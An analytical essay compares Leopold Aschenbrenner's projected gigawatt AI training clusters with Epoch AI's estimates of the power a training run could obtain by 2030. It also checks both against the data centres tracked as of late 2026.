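# Aschenbrenner's gigawatt training clusters and Epoch AI's 2030 power limits

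## The two projections in the same units

Developers train large AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the data centres that house these chips now draw as much electricity as towns. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the number of operations used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Larger training runs have so far produced more capable models, so forecasts of advanced AI often depend on how long this growth can last. A shortage of electricity is one of the first things that could stop it.

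In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projected that the largest cluster of AI training chips would need about 10 gigawatts of power around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030. Two months later, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated that one training run could get 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single site, or 2 to 45 gigawatts across many.

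Most of the apparent disagreement between the two projections about electricity supply comes from different assumptions about chips and the length of training. That part disappears when both projections are converted to the same units, but some of the difference remains.

### Power, hardware and training compute

Power is the rate of electricity use. One gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A cluster that draws 100 GW for a year uses 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what the United States generates annually.

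A data centre's power can be reported as IT power, which covers servers, network equipment and storage, or as facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. Facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power in Epoch AI's survey of 96 AI data centres. For example, Epoch AI's database lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with two buildings running. Both 2024 projections include cooling, so they are figures for facility power.

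Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The unit measures speed and does not imply a fixed amount of electricity. A later chip that runs twice as fast as an H100 on the same power counts as two H100-equivalents, each using half the power of an H100.

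The count also depends on how many bits a chip uses for each number. Epoch AI's 2024 report defined the H100-equivalent at 16 bits, while its current database uses 8. The choice can change the count by a factor of two. Epoch AI counted a cluster of 100,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips as 66,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and 33,000 at 8 bits.

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. A training cluster is a set of chips, at one site or several linked sites, that can train a model together. A training run is one continuous use of a cluster to train one model, and distributed training spreads a run over data centres in different places.

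Two lines of arithmetic connect these quantities:

> training compute = H100-equivalents × speed of an H100 × share of that speed achieved × duration
>
> power = H100-equivalents × watts per H100-equivalent

Training duration appears only in the first line. A cluster that trains for six months instead of three does twice as much arithmetic at the same power. Neither line includes what forecasters call algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same result with less compute. Forecasters multiply training compute by this progress to get "effective compute". The figures in the comparison below don't include algorithmic progress.

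### Aschenbrenner's table

Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projects what the largest clusters would look like if training compute kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year.

| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW |
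| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW |
| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW |

The first row is based on outside estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, to train GPT-4. An H100 is two to three times as fast, which gives 10,000 H100-equivalents. For the cost, Aschenbrenner assumes a dollar per chip-hour over two to three years. This covers the whole cluster, whereas the often-quoted $100 million for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rental.

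From there everything grows tenfold every two years except cost, which grows more slowly because Aschenbrenner assumes that computation per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Without that improvement, ten-thousandfold growth over eight years would raise the cost from $500 million to $5 trillion. His estimate is about $1 trillion.

Aschenbrenner assumes a round 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent throughout his projection, from 2022 to 2030. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the analyst firm SemiAnalysis put the total with cooling, networking and storage at about 1,400. He keeps the figure constant because he expects that, once designers have specialised chips for AI and gone down to the lowest workable precision, the remaining gains in computation per watt will come mostly from manufacturing processes, which improve slowly. This is still a strong assumption, since it means that the chips of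 2030 do no more arithmetic per watt than those of 2022. Epoch AI found that the chips developers use for machine learning improved by 28% a year on this measure between 2010 and 2024.

A second assumption in the table is that the trend in training compute, half an OOM a year, comes entirely from extra hardware. Some of the historical growth came from longer training runs, which need no extra chips.

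Aschenbrenner's figures are, as he says, "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations", but he also means them as a forecast. He writes that "we are headed to" clusters of this size by the end of the decade.

### Epoch AI's question

Epoch AI asked the narrower question of whether training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year, could technically keep growing at that rate until 2030. The report doesn't address whether companies will want to pay for it. It estimates the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow. The ranges are 80% intervals, meaning that Epoch sees an 80% chance that the true value lies inside.

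| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, single site | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power, distributed | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The data row includes text, images and video, and allows for repeated use. Latency limits training because each step has to wait for the one before and takes some minimum time. Even unlimited hardware could therefore complete only so many steps in a run of several months.

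Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, and that developers will probably run short of power first, then chips. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph.

The estimate is deliberately cautious about power. Epoch couldn't tell how far an all-out effort would get, so it assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Epoch thought developers could probably reach 2e29 FLOP, but it didn't predict that they would try or rule out a determined builder going further.

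### The same training compute

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster stands four OOMs above GPT-4's. Four OOMs on top of 2e25 FLOP is 2e29, which is Epoch's number.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Aschenbrenner took his inputs from Epoch. The essay's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, credits Epoch's estimates for both the long-run trend and GPT-4's training compute of 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP.

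The agreement is also partly luck. Aschenbrenner starts from GPT-4 in 2022 and assumes growth of half an OOM, or 3.2x, a year for eight years. Epoch starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and assumes 4.1x a year for six years, which gives 3.8e25 × 4.1⁶, or about 2e29 FLOP. Llama used only about twice GPT-4's compute, and that slow growth between 2022 and 2024 offsets Epoch's faster rate. If Epoch had started from GPT-4 in 2022, its rate would have given 1.6e30 FLOP. The agreement should therefore be trusted only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch's later work gives a similar figure, though. In September 2025 it put the trend for 2030 at about 1e29 FLOP.

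### From 135 gigawatts to 6

Aschenbrenner's projection requires 100 GW, even though the two projections involve roughly the same amount of computation. Epoch's calculation of power demand shows where the electricity goes.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that each needed 1,700 watts. The chip itself uses 700 watts, the rest of the server and the network bring the total to about double that, and cooling and power distribution add a fifth more. Epoch's later method lowers the server and network multiplier from 1.96 to 1.82. The cluster therefore needed 27 MW by the original estimate. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute and, with nothing else changed, 5,000 times the power. Epoch then divides that power by the expected gains from three improvements.

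| Step | Factor | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, scaled up | × 5,000 | 135 GW |
| More efficient chips | ÷ 4 | 34 GW |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | ÷ 2 | 17 GW |
| Longer training | ÷ 3 | 6 GW |

The top row is close to Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, which is roughly the power the trend in compute would require if chips, number formats and training times did not change.

The first of the three divisors is, if anything, modest. It assumes that the 28% annual improvement continues for six years. A later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that the leading AI chips had been improving by 40% a year, which would compound to more than sevenfold over the same period. The second divisor is a one-off gain that was already under way in 2024, when some developers had begun to train at 8 bits. Epoch assumed no further gain from 4-bit formats.

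The third division, for longer runs, is the weakest. It assumes that runs triple in length, from Llama's 72 days to about 215. Epoch based this on past growth of 20% a year, but while a model trains for seven months, better methods appear that it can't use. The EPRI paper projects that run length will grow by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, and *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs stay at Llama's length, this division no longer applies and the same 2e29 FLOP needs 17 GW. The EPRI paper forecasts 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030, with the caveat that a limit on duration might slow the growth of compute instead of increasing power, since developers who can't train for longer may train smaller models.

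Comparing hardware counts provides a check that doesn't depend on Llama's power use. Epoch AI calculates that 16 million H100-equivalents could perform 2e29 FLOP in six months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Aschenbrenner's table has 100 million, about six times as many. Epoch's use of 8-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of two, and its six-month training run, compared with the 100 days or so that people have guessed for GPT-4, accounts for another 1.8. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from Aschenbrenner's rounding. At the same 40%, his 10,000 H100-equivalents for GPT-4 would have done 3.5e25 FLOP in 100 days, well above the 2e25 that GPT-4 took.

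The difference in power per H100-equivalent accounts for the rest of the gap. A fourfold gain in efficiency reduces Epoch's figure from 1,700 watts to 425, at which 16 million H100-equivalents draw just under 7 GW.

The growth of actual clusters points to a similar amount of hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of over 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5x a year, noticeably slower than training compute has grown. At that pace, 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 would become about 16 million in 2030. The exact match with Epoch's figure is a coincidence, but the gap to 100 million is too large to be explained by chance.

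Epoch's Berg and Ho (2025) made the comparison with Aschenbrenner directly in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, which imagines a US government project that pools the country's AI chips by the end of 2027. They estimated that the project would have 27 million H100-equivalents drawing 7.4 GW, and concluded that a data centre of the size Aschenbrenner expected for 2028 could train a model about one order of magnitude larger than he had estimated. Their figures imply about 270 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, which is less than the 2024 report implies for 2030. Their estimate is therefore at the optimistic end, but it differs from Aschenbrenner's in the same direction as the 2024 report's.

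### Who keeps the savings

One disagreement survives all this. When chips become more efficient, do builders use less power or do more computing?

Epoch's demand calculation takes compute from the trend, so any gain in efficiency lowers the power needed. Aschenbrenner instead writes that, given an unexpected breakthrough in computation per watt, "I'd expect the same power expenditure, just bigger OOM compute gains". On this view, builders in 2030 will want 100 GW whatever chips they have. With Epoch's three improvements, a 100 GW cluster would perform between 3e30 and 4e30 FLOP in one run, more than fifteen times the trend. That much compute is above Epoch's range for power but within its range for chips.

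Aschenbrenner's table doesn't really support the parenthesis. It derives hardware from compute and power from hardware, so a lower wattage per H100-equivalent would reduce the power figures in its last column. The parenthesis also refers only to "unexpected" gains, and an improvement of 28% a year is the historical norm. Aschenbrenner sets ordinary gains aside as limited and never argues that builders would use them to add compute.

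The rest of the chapter, however, suggests a forecast of spending. It bases what companies would invest on what they could earn with AI, names the cluster after its price, and allows that $1 trillion might buy 4.5 OOMs instead of 4. Situational Awareness is at least consistent when read this way. If the 100 GW is instead meant as the power required for 2e29 FLOP, it is too high by a factor of 6 to 17, depending on how long the training lasts.

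Epoch's 6 GW figure is an estimate of the power needed to stay on trend, and Epoch doesn't claim that developers would stop there. For supply, Epoch starts with the power a developer could get and calculates how much compute it would support. The upper end of that range, 2e30 FLOP, is ten times the trend.

According to Epoch AI's work with EPRI, the power behind frontier training runs had been growing by 2.2x a year while their compute grew by 4 to 5x. Builders had used some of the efficiency gains to increase compute and some to limit power use. Starting from Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 MW in 2022, growth of 2.2x a year leads to about 5.5 GW in 2030. Reaching 100 GW by then would require sustained growth of more than 3x a year.

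A $1 trillion cluster in 2030 would need about 57 GW if chips are half its cost, as Aschenbrenner assumes. This estimate uses Epoch's 2024 figures of $30,000 and 1,700 watts per H100, and its projection that each dollar of chips will draw twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a leading system in 2030 that costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. At that ratio, a $1 trillion system would need 45 GW.

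A cluster that actually cost a trillion dollars would need about 50 GW, half of Aschenbrenner's figure and about eight times what Epoch's trend requires. In the same units, the two projections differ mainly in spending. Epoch estimates that the hardware for its training run would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks a cluster of about $100 billion would likely be enough for AGI. But a developer who wanted the trillion-dollar cluster would need about as much power as the upper end of Epoch's range for what a single developer could obtain.

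## How much power one training run could get by 2030

A training run that follows Epoch's trend would need 6 to 17 GW in 2030, depending on how long it lasts. Whether a developer can get that much power depends partly on whether it must all go to one site, so Epoch separately estimated how much a single site and a network of sites could get.

### A single site

A data centre can buy power directly from a neighbouring plant or draw it from the grid. When Epoch AI looked at the first option in 2024, the leading example was an Amazon campus in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. Two utilities were trying to limit Amazon to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let it avoid its share of grid costs. Only about 27 US plants were larger than 2.5 GW, and their owners had probably committed much of the output already. Epoch found only two plants above 3 GW built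 since 2000, one of which took five years to build. It thought no existing or planned plant was likely to supply a neighbouring data centre with more than 3 GW by 2030.

Epoch used Northern Virginia as a guide to how much power the grid could supply to one campus. The region had the country's largest concentration of data centres, nearly 300, with connections for 5 GW in total. The main utility expected growth of 10 to 15% a year, which would take the region to about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch considered a single campus above 10 GW unlikely because it would need more electricity than all of the region's data centres together.

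Epoch's final range for one site was 1 to 5 GW. The low end is roughly the size of Amazon's contract, and the high end is the size of Stargate, a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning for 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find. The range reflects what companies had bought or proposed by mid-2024, and nobody had measured how much power the grid could deliver to one site.

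How much training a 5 GW site could support depends on how long the run lasts. With the chips Epoch AI expects in 2030, the site would perform about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch estimates that reaching the trend's 2e29 FLOP would take more than 300 days, which is longer than the two to nine months it assumes for training runs elsewhere in the same report. Epoch also argues, in its work on training times, that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If frontier runs stay at around two months, a 5 GW site would perform only about 4e28 FLOP, a fifth of the trend.

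### A network of sites

Spreading a run over many data centres removes the local limit, and the question becomes how much of the country's data centre power one developer can control. Epoch's central estimate goes like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All US data centres, 2024 | 20 GW average use ÷ about half of capacity | 40 GW |
| All US data centres, 2030 | 40 GW growing 15% a year | 90 GW |
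| Non-AI uses, 2030 | 37 GW growing 8% a year | 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 90 − 60 | 30 GW |
| Largest developer | 33% of 30 GW | 10 GW |
| One training run | 80% of 10 GW | 8 GW |

The 80% interval around this 8 GW estimate runs from 2 to 45 GW. It is wide largely because AI gets the capacity left over after other uses, so a small change in total growth has a large effect on how much AI gets. If US capacity grows by 10% a year instead of 15%, the same calculation gives 3 GW for one run. At 20% it gives 16 GW, and at 30%, the top of the range Epoch thought achievable, it gives 35 GW.

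Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would need more power than the 90 GW that Epoch projected for all US data centres combined. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) later forecast a total of 118 GW for 2030, 52% more than the firm had forecast seven months earlier. A 100 GW cluster would still use 85% of that total.

Epoch's figure of 30 GW for AI now looks low. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of US data centre capacity, which would mean about 60 GW in 2030 if AI reaches that share by then. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

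### One developer's share

The last two rows of the table are weaker. Epoch took the 33% from Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that share at about a quarter at the end of 2025, with about half of Google's computing going to its cloud business. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, probably used around a tenth of the world's operating AI hardware, and OpenAI used 10 to 15%.

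These are shares of a world total, and a developer that keeps most of its hardware in the United States will have a larger share of the US total. The leaders are also growing faster than everyone else. Epoch supposes, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and that their combined share grows by a third each year. They would then hold about 63% by the end of 2029, or nearly a third each if they split it evenly. A 33% share was too high for any lab in 2025 but isn't absurd for 2030.

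The 80% for training assumes that a developer uses as much compute to run last year's model for customers as it used to train it, and that training compute quadruples every year. Four-fifths of this year's compute is then available for the new model. This calculation leaves out research, which uses most of the compute that developers don't use to serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs that produced OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its models, so final runs accounted for about 7% of the total.

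That figure doesn't quite refute the 80%, because it is a share of a year's spending, while Epoch's 80% is the share of capacity a developer could commit when a large run begins. A company that gave one run 80% of its chips for a month, and trained nothing else all year, would also have a yearly share of about 7%.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in mid-2024, allows a more direct check. Epoch estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. OpenAI's total hardware grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it probably had around 200,000 at mid-year. The run would then have used 20 to 50% of OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI chose that share, and a developer that wanted to set a record could commit more.

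If AI gets 60 GW, one developer has 10 to 15% of it, and a single run uses 20 to 50% of that developer's share, Epoch's method gives 1 to 4.5 GW for the run. If the largest developer's share rises to a third, the range is 4 to 10 GW. Epoch's estimate of 8 GW is still reasonable, mostly because it assumed too little power for AI but too much concentration in a single run, and these errors offset each other. OpenAI's plans also support the estimate. The company has forecast internally that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, a run using 20 to 50% of it would draw 2.4 to 6 GW, three years before the 2030 date of Epoch's estimate.

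### Does distance matter?

All this assumes that data centres hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart can train the same model together. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that power would be "a lot easier" to find if it were spread over 100 locations, but left open whether training would work that way.

The most detailed answer is a design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025. It places a data centre beside each of 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States and links them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW that it rarely uses, for a total of about 10 GW. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could over a year because it runs only when local demand peaks.

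Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its own part of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange and combine their results and make the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. Epoch imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 2,000 trillion tokens of data (a token is roughly a word or part of one). With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run would need 1.8 million updates, and finishing in 100 days would leave just under five seconds for each.

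Epoch allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that communication adds at most 5% to the training time. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the data takes another 190 milliseconds if neighbouring sites are connected at 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the buildings.

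Such a cluster would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. This is less than Epoch's 2024 figure for a site half the size, because the design uses chips on sale in 2025, at about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, and the estimate is based on 30% of their peak speed.

The calculation is most sensitive to the batch size. Epoch extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments on how large a batch can get before extra data stops helping much. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches had to stay that small, each one would take about a quarter of a second to process, and the exchange would nearly double the length of the run. More fibre would remove most of that delay, since the signal's travel time is short.

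Epoch doubts that these particular plants could provide so much power. A network also has more points of failure than a single campus, and builders would need permits in many states. Epoch expects developers to seek the largest single sites they can get and to spread out only when they have to, probably above 10 GW. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a larger campus would need several of them or its own power plants. The distance between sites complicates training, but it isn't what limits a run to 8 GW.

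### New gas plants

Epoch's 2024 ranges allow only for the growth forecasters expected, so they aren't physical ceilings. Epoch thought a developer could get significantly more power by paying for new power stations and planning three to five years ahead. Aschenbrenner's case for 100 GW depends on that kind of construction.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could power a 100 GW cluster with natural gas. The shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for almost 150 GW from simple generators or 250 GW from more efficient combined-cycle plants. The cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, at just under $1,000 per kilowatt, and take about two years to build. He calls the barriers "entirely self-made", by which he means climate commitments,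 permitting rules and utility regulation.

Aschenbrenner's number of wells is somewhat low by his own figures. If 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day supports 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, 100 GW needs over 14 billion, or 1,400 wells at the output he assumes for each. Simple generators are quicker to install but would need 2,400 wells. Even so, 40 rigs could drill that many in under two years, so the gas itself isn't the difficulty. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that US gas production would need to grow by 10 to 20% for AI and by about as much again for exports, and it describes both increases as technically achievable. But exporters would compete for the same gas. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* puts the export capacity planned for 2025 to 2029 at 13.9 billion cubic feet a day, about what Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would burn.

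Epoch agreed in 2024 that developers could afford the plants. It estimated that power would add about 40% to the cost of chips by 2030, and noted that the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Its doubts were about the infrastructure that carries gas to the plants and electricity to the data centres. New transmission lines take about ten years, new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. NextEra's chief executive saw pipelines as a further obstacle.

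Some of these waits have grown since. Transformers now take four to five years to get, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, and Epoch found in late 2025 that requests to connect loads over 200 MW to the grid were taking more than 55 months.

Gas turbines have also become scarce. In July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In December 2025, its backlog ran only into 2028 (Epoch AI, 2025, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*). GE Vernova and Siemens together plan to produce about 54 GW of turbines a year by 2028 for customers worldwide, so a 100 GW cluster would need nearly two years of their combined output.

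Aschenbrenner's two-year build time also looks optimistic. Large combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48 months from order to operation, by Epoch's figures. Smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months, but those based on jet engines can cost over 50% more. A 50% premium would raise his $100 billion to $150 billion. Someone building a trillion-dollar cluster might well accept that, but a 2031 delivery date would be a bigger problem because the cluster is due in 2030.

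Developers are trying to bypass the grid by generating electricity on site. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of gas plants announced for US data centres, although it could find a target date for only 56% of that capacity. It estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's cluster alone would take a decade to connect, so most of its power would have to come from its own plants. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, and anything much larger needs its own major gas pipeline.

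### Epoch's 2025 reassessment

By December 2025 Epoch was more optimistic than in its 2024 report, arguing that power would add "months — but not years" to the time it takes to build AI data centres in the United States. Many analysts disagree. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, for example, treats electricity as the most binding constraint on the country's computing capacity.

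US electricity supply barely grew for decades. Real prices stayed flat as well, so Epoch infers that there was little demand for more power, rather than that the country can't build. Now there is demand, and the buyers aren't very sensitive to price. The chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as its power, so even a tripling of power prices wouldn't put developers off.

Epoch then looked for ways to supply 100 GW, a deliberately high estimate of what all US AI data centres might need by 2030. Turbine makers planned to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by then, though only some would go to American data centres. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW over five years, equivalent to about 40 GW of steady supply. The largest and least certain source was spare capacity on the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons of the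 year. One study found that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their use at such times by a total of 0.25% over the year. Google has agreed to make such cuts in two states. Epoch concedes that nobody has tried this on close to that scale and that the estimate may be too high.

The evidence since then is mixed. BloombergNEF's higher forecast suggests that developers are finding more power than analysts expected. But BloombergNEF also calculates that AI chip sales imply 207 GW of new US data centres between 2023 and 2033, and expects energy constraints to prevent 63 GW of that. Epoch is probably right that a lack of power won't stop the growth of AI data centres in the United States, but its estimate of a delay of months seems too optimistic for developers who haven't already ordered turbines, given the backlog.

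Epoch's 100 GW figure covers the whole American AI industry, and Aschenbrenner's cluster would need all of it. If the industry got 100 GW by 2030, the largest training run would get about 26 GW under the shares in Epoch's 2024 estimate. If its developer instead had a 10 to 15% share, as OpenAI did in 2025, and used half of it for one run, that run would get 5 to 7.5 GW.

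## What had been built by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's table lists a training cluster with about 1 GW of power and 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, and one with ten times as much of both for 2028. The sites to compare with the 2026 figures are now complete, and any very large site due in 2028 should already be under construction. Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is the most detailed public record of these sites.

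### How Epoch measures a data centre

Companies often don't disclose a site's capacity, but analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment. At most modern AI data centres, this equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that the IT power. At a Google site in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

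Permits and company documents provide a check. For example, SpaceX reported in a stock market filing that the first part of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of computing power. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. The 121 chillers visible from above could support about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry.

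Computing capacity is harder to observe. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the types the owner was buying about three months earlier and calculates how many the site could power. Any error in the power estimate therefore carries over to the chip count.

Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW. The database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably found most of the record holders.

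### The 2026 row

At the start of November 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, an Amazon data centre in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put it at 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest. The difference between the two sites is well within the margin of error.

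Aschenbrenner's 1 GW is facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. With Epoch's default allowances for that overhead, New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW and Colossus 2 about 1.7 GW. Colossus 2 has the most computing hardware, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene has 1.019 million and uses 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* entry. Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 were therefore accurate to within a factor of two, and if anything slightly low.

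Aschenbrenner's round figure of 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent was about right for 2026. Abilene and Colossus 2 need between 1,100 and 1,200 watts, including overhead. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, needs about 1,500.

Epoch AI's short-term forecasts were slightly too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Judging by its current records, with the same allowances for overhead, three have done so, each two to four months late. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta were still below 1 GW in late November. Construction at these five sites was already well advanced a year ago, so plans for 2028 could easily slip by more.

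### The 2028 row

The plans for 2028 are much further from Aschenbrenner's table.

| | Aschenbrenner | Largest site in Epoch's records |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, 2026 | 1 GW | 1.7 GW (Colossus 2) |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) |
| Facility power, 2028 | 10 GW | 2.7 to 3.2 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | 10 million | 5.1 million (Stargate New Mexico, planned) |

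Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest tracked plan by power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* entry projects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. As of July 2026, only 369 MW was running, and two-thirds of the planned total was to come from nine buildings whose sites Microsoft was still levelling. The plan has already slipped once. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027.

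The largest computing capacity planned for 2028 is in New Mexico, at a site that Oracle is equipping for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* entry projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. Fuel cells will supply the campus with up to 2.45 GW. The campus would have a quarter of the power Aschenbrenner expected for 2028, but half of the computing hardware.

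The shortfall is smaller in chips than in power because chips are becoming more efficient. Abilene uses about 810 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and Epoch expects New Mexico to use about 340. Aschenbrenner kept power per H100-equivalent constant, so his figure for 2028 is roughly twice what the New Mexico site would need.

The 5.1 million figure is less certain than the power figure because it depends on which chips Oracle can buy in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a change to a similar assumption for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch had expected the site to use only Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. In October 2026 it revised its projection to replace many of them with the current B300, which lowered the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. A similar change in New Mexico would mean that Aschenbrenner's 2028 figure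 for chips was more than three times too high.

Companies have announced much larger projects than these. In July 2026, Meta said it would expand Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana, from 2 GW to 5 GW (Tom's Hardware, *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*). Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* entry, updated in late November, projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW at the end of 2029.

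Some caution about announcements is justified. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. Uptime concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the power used at sites that open but fall short of their planned capacity.

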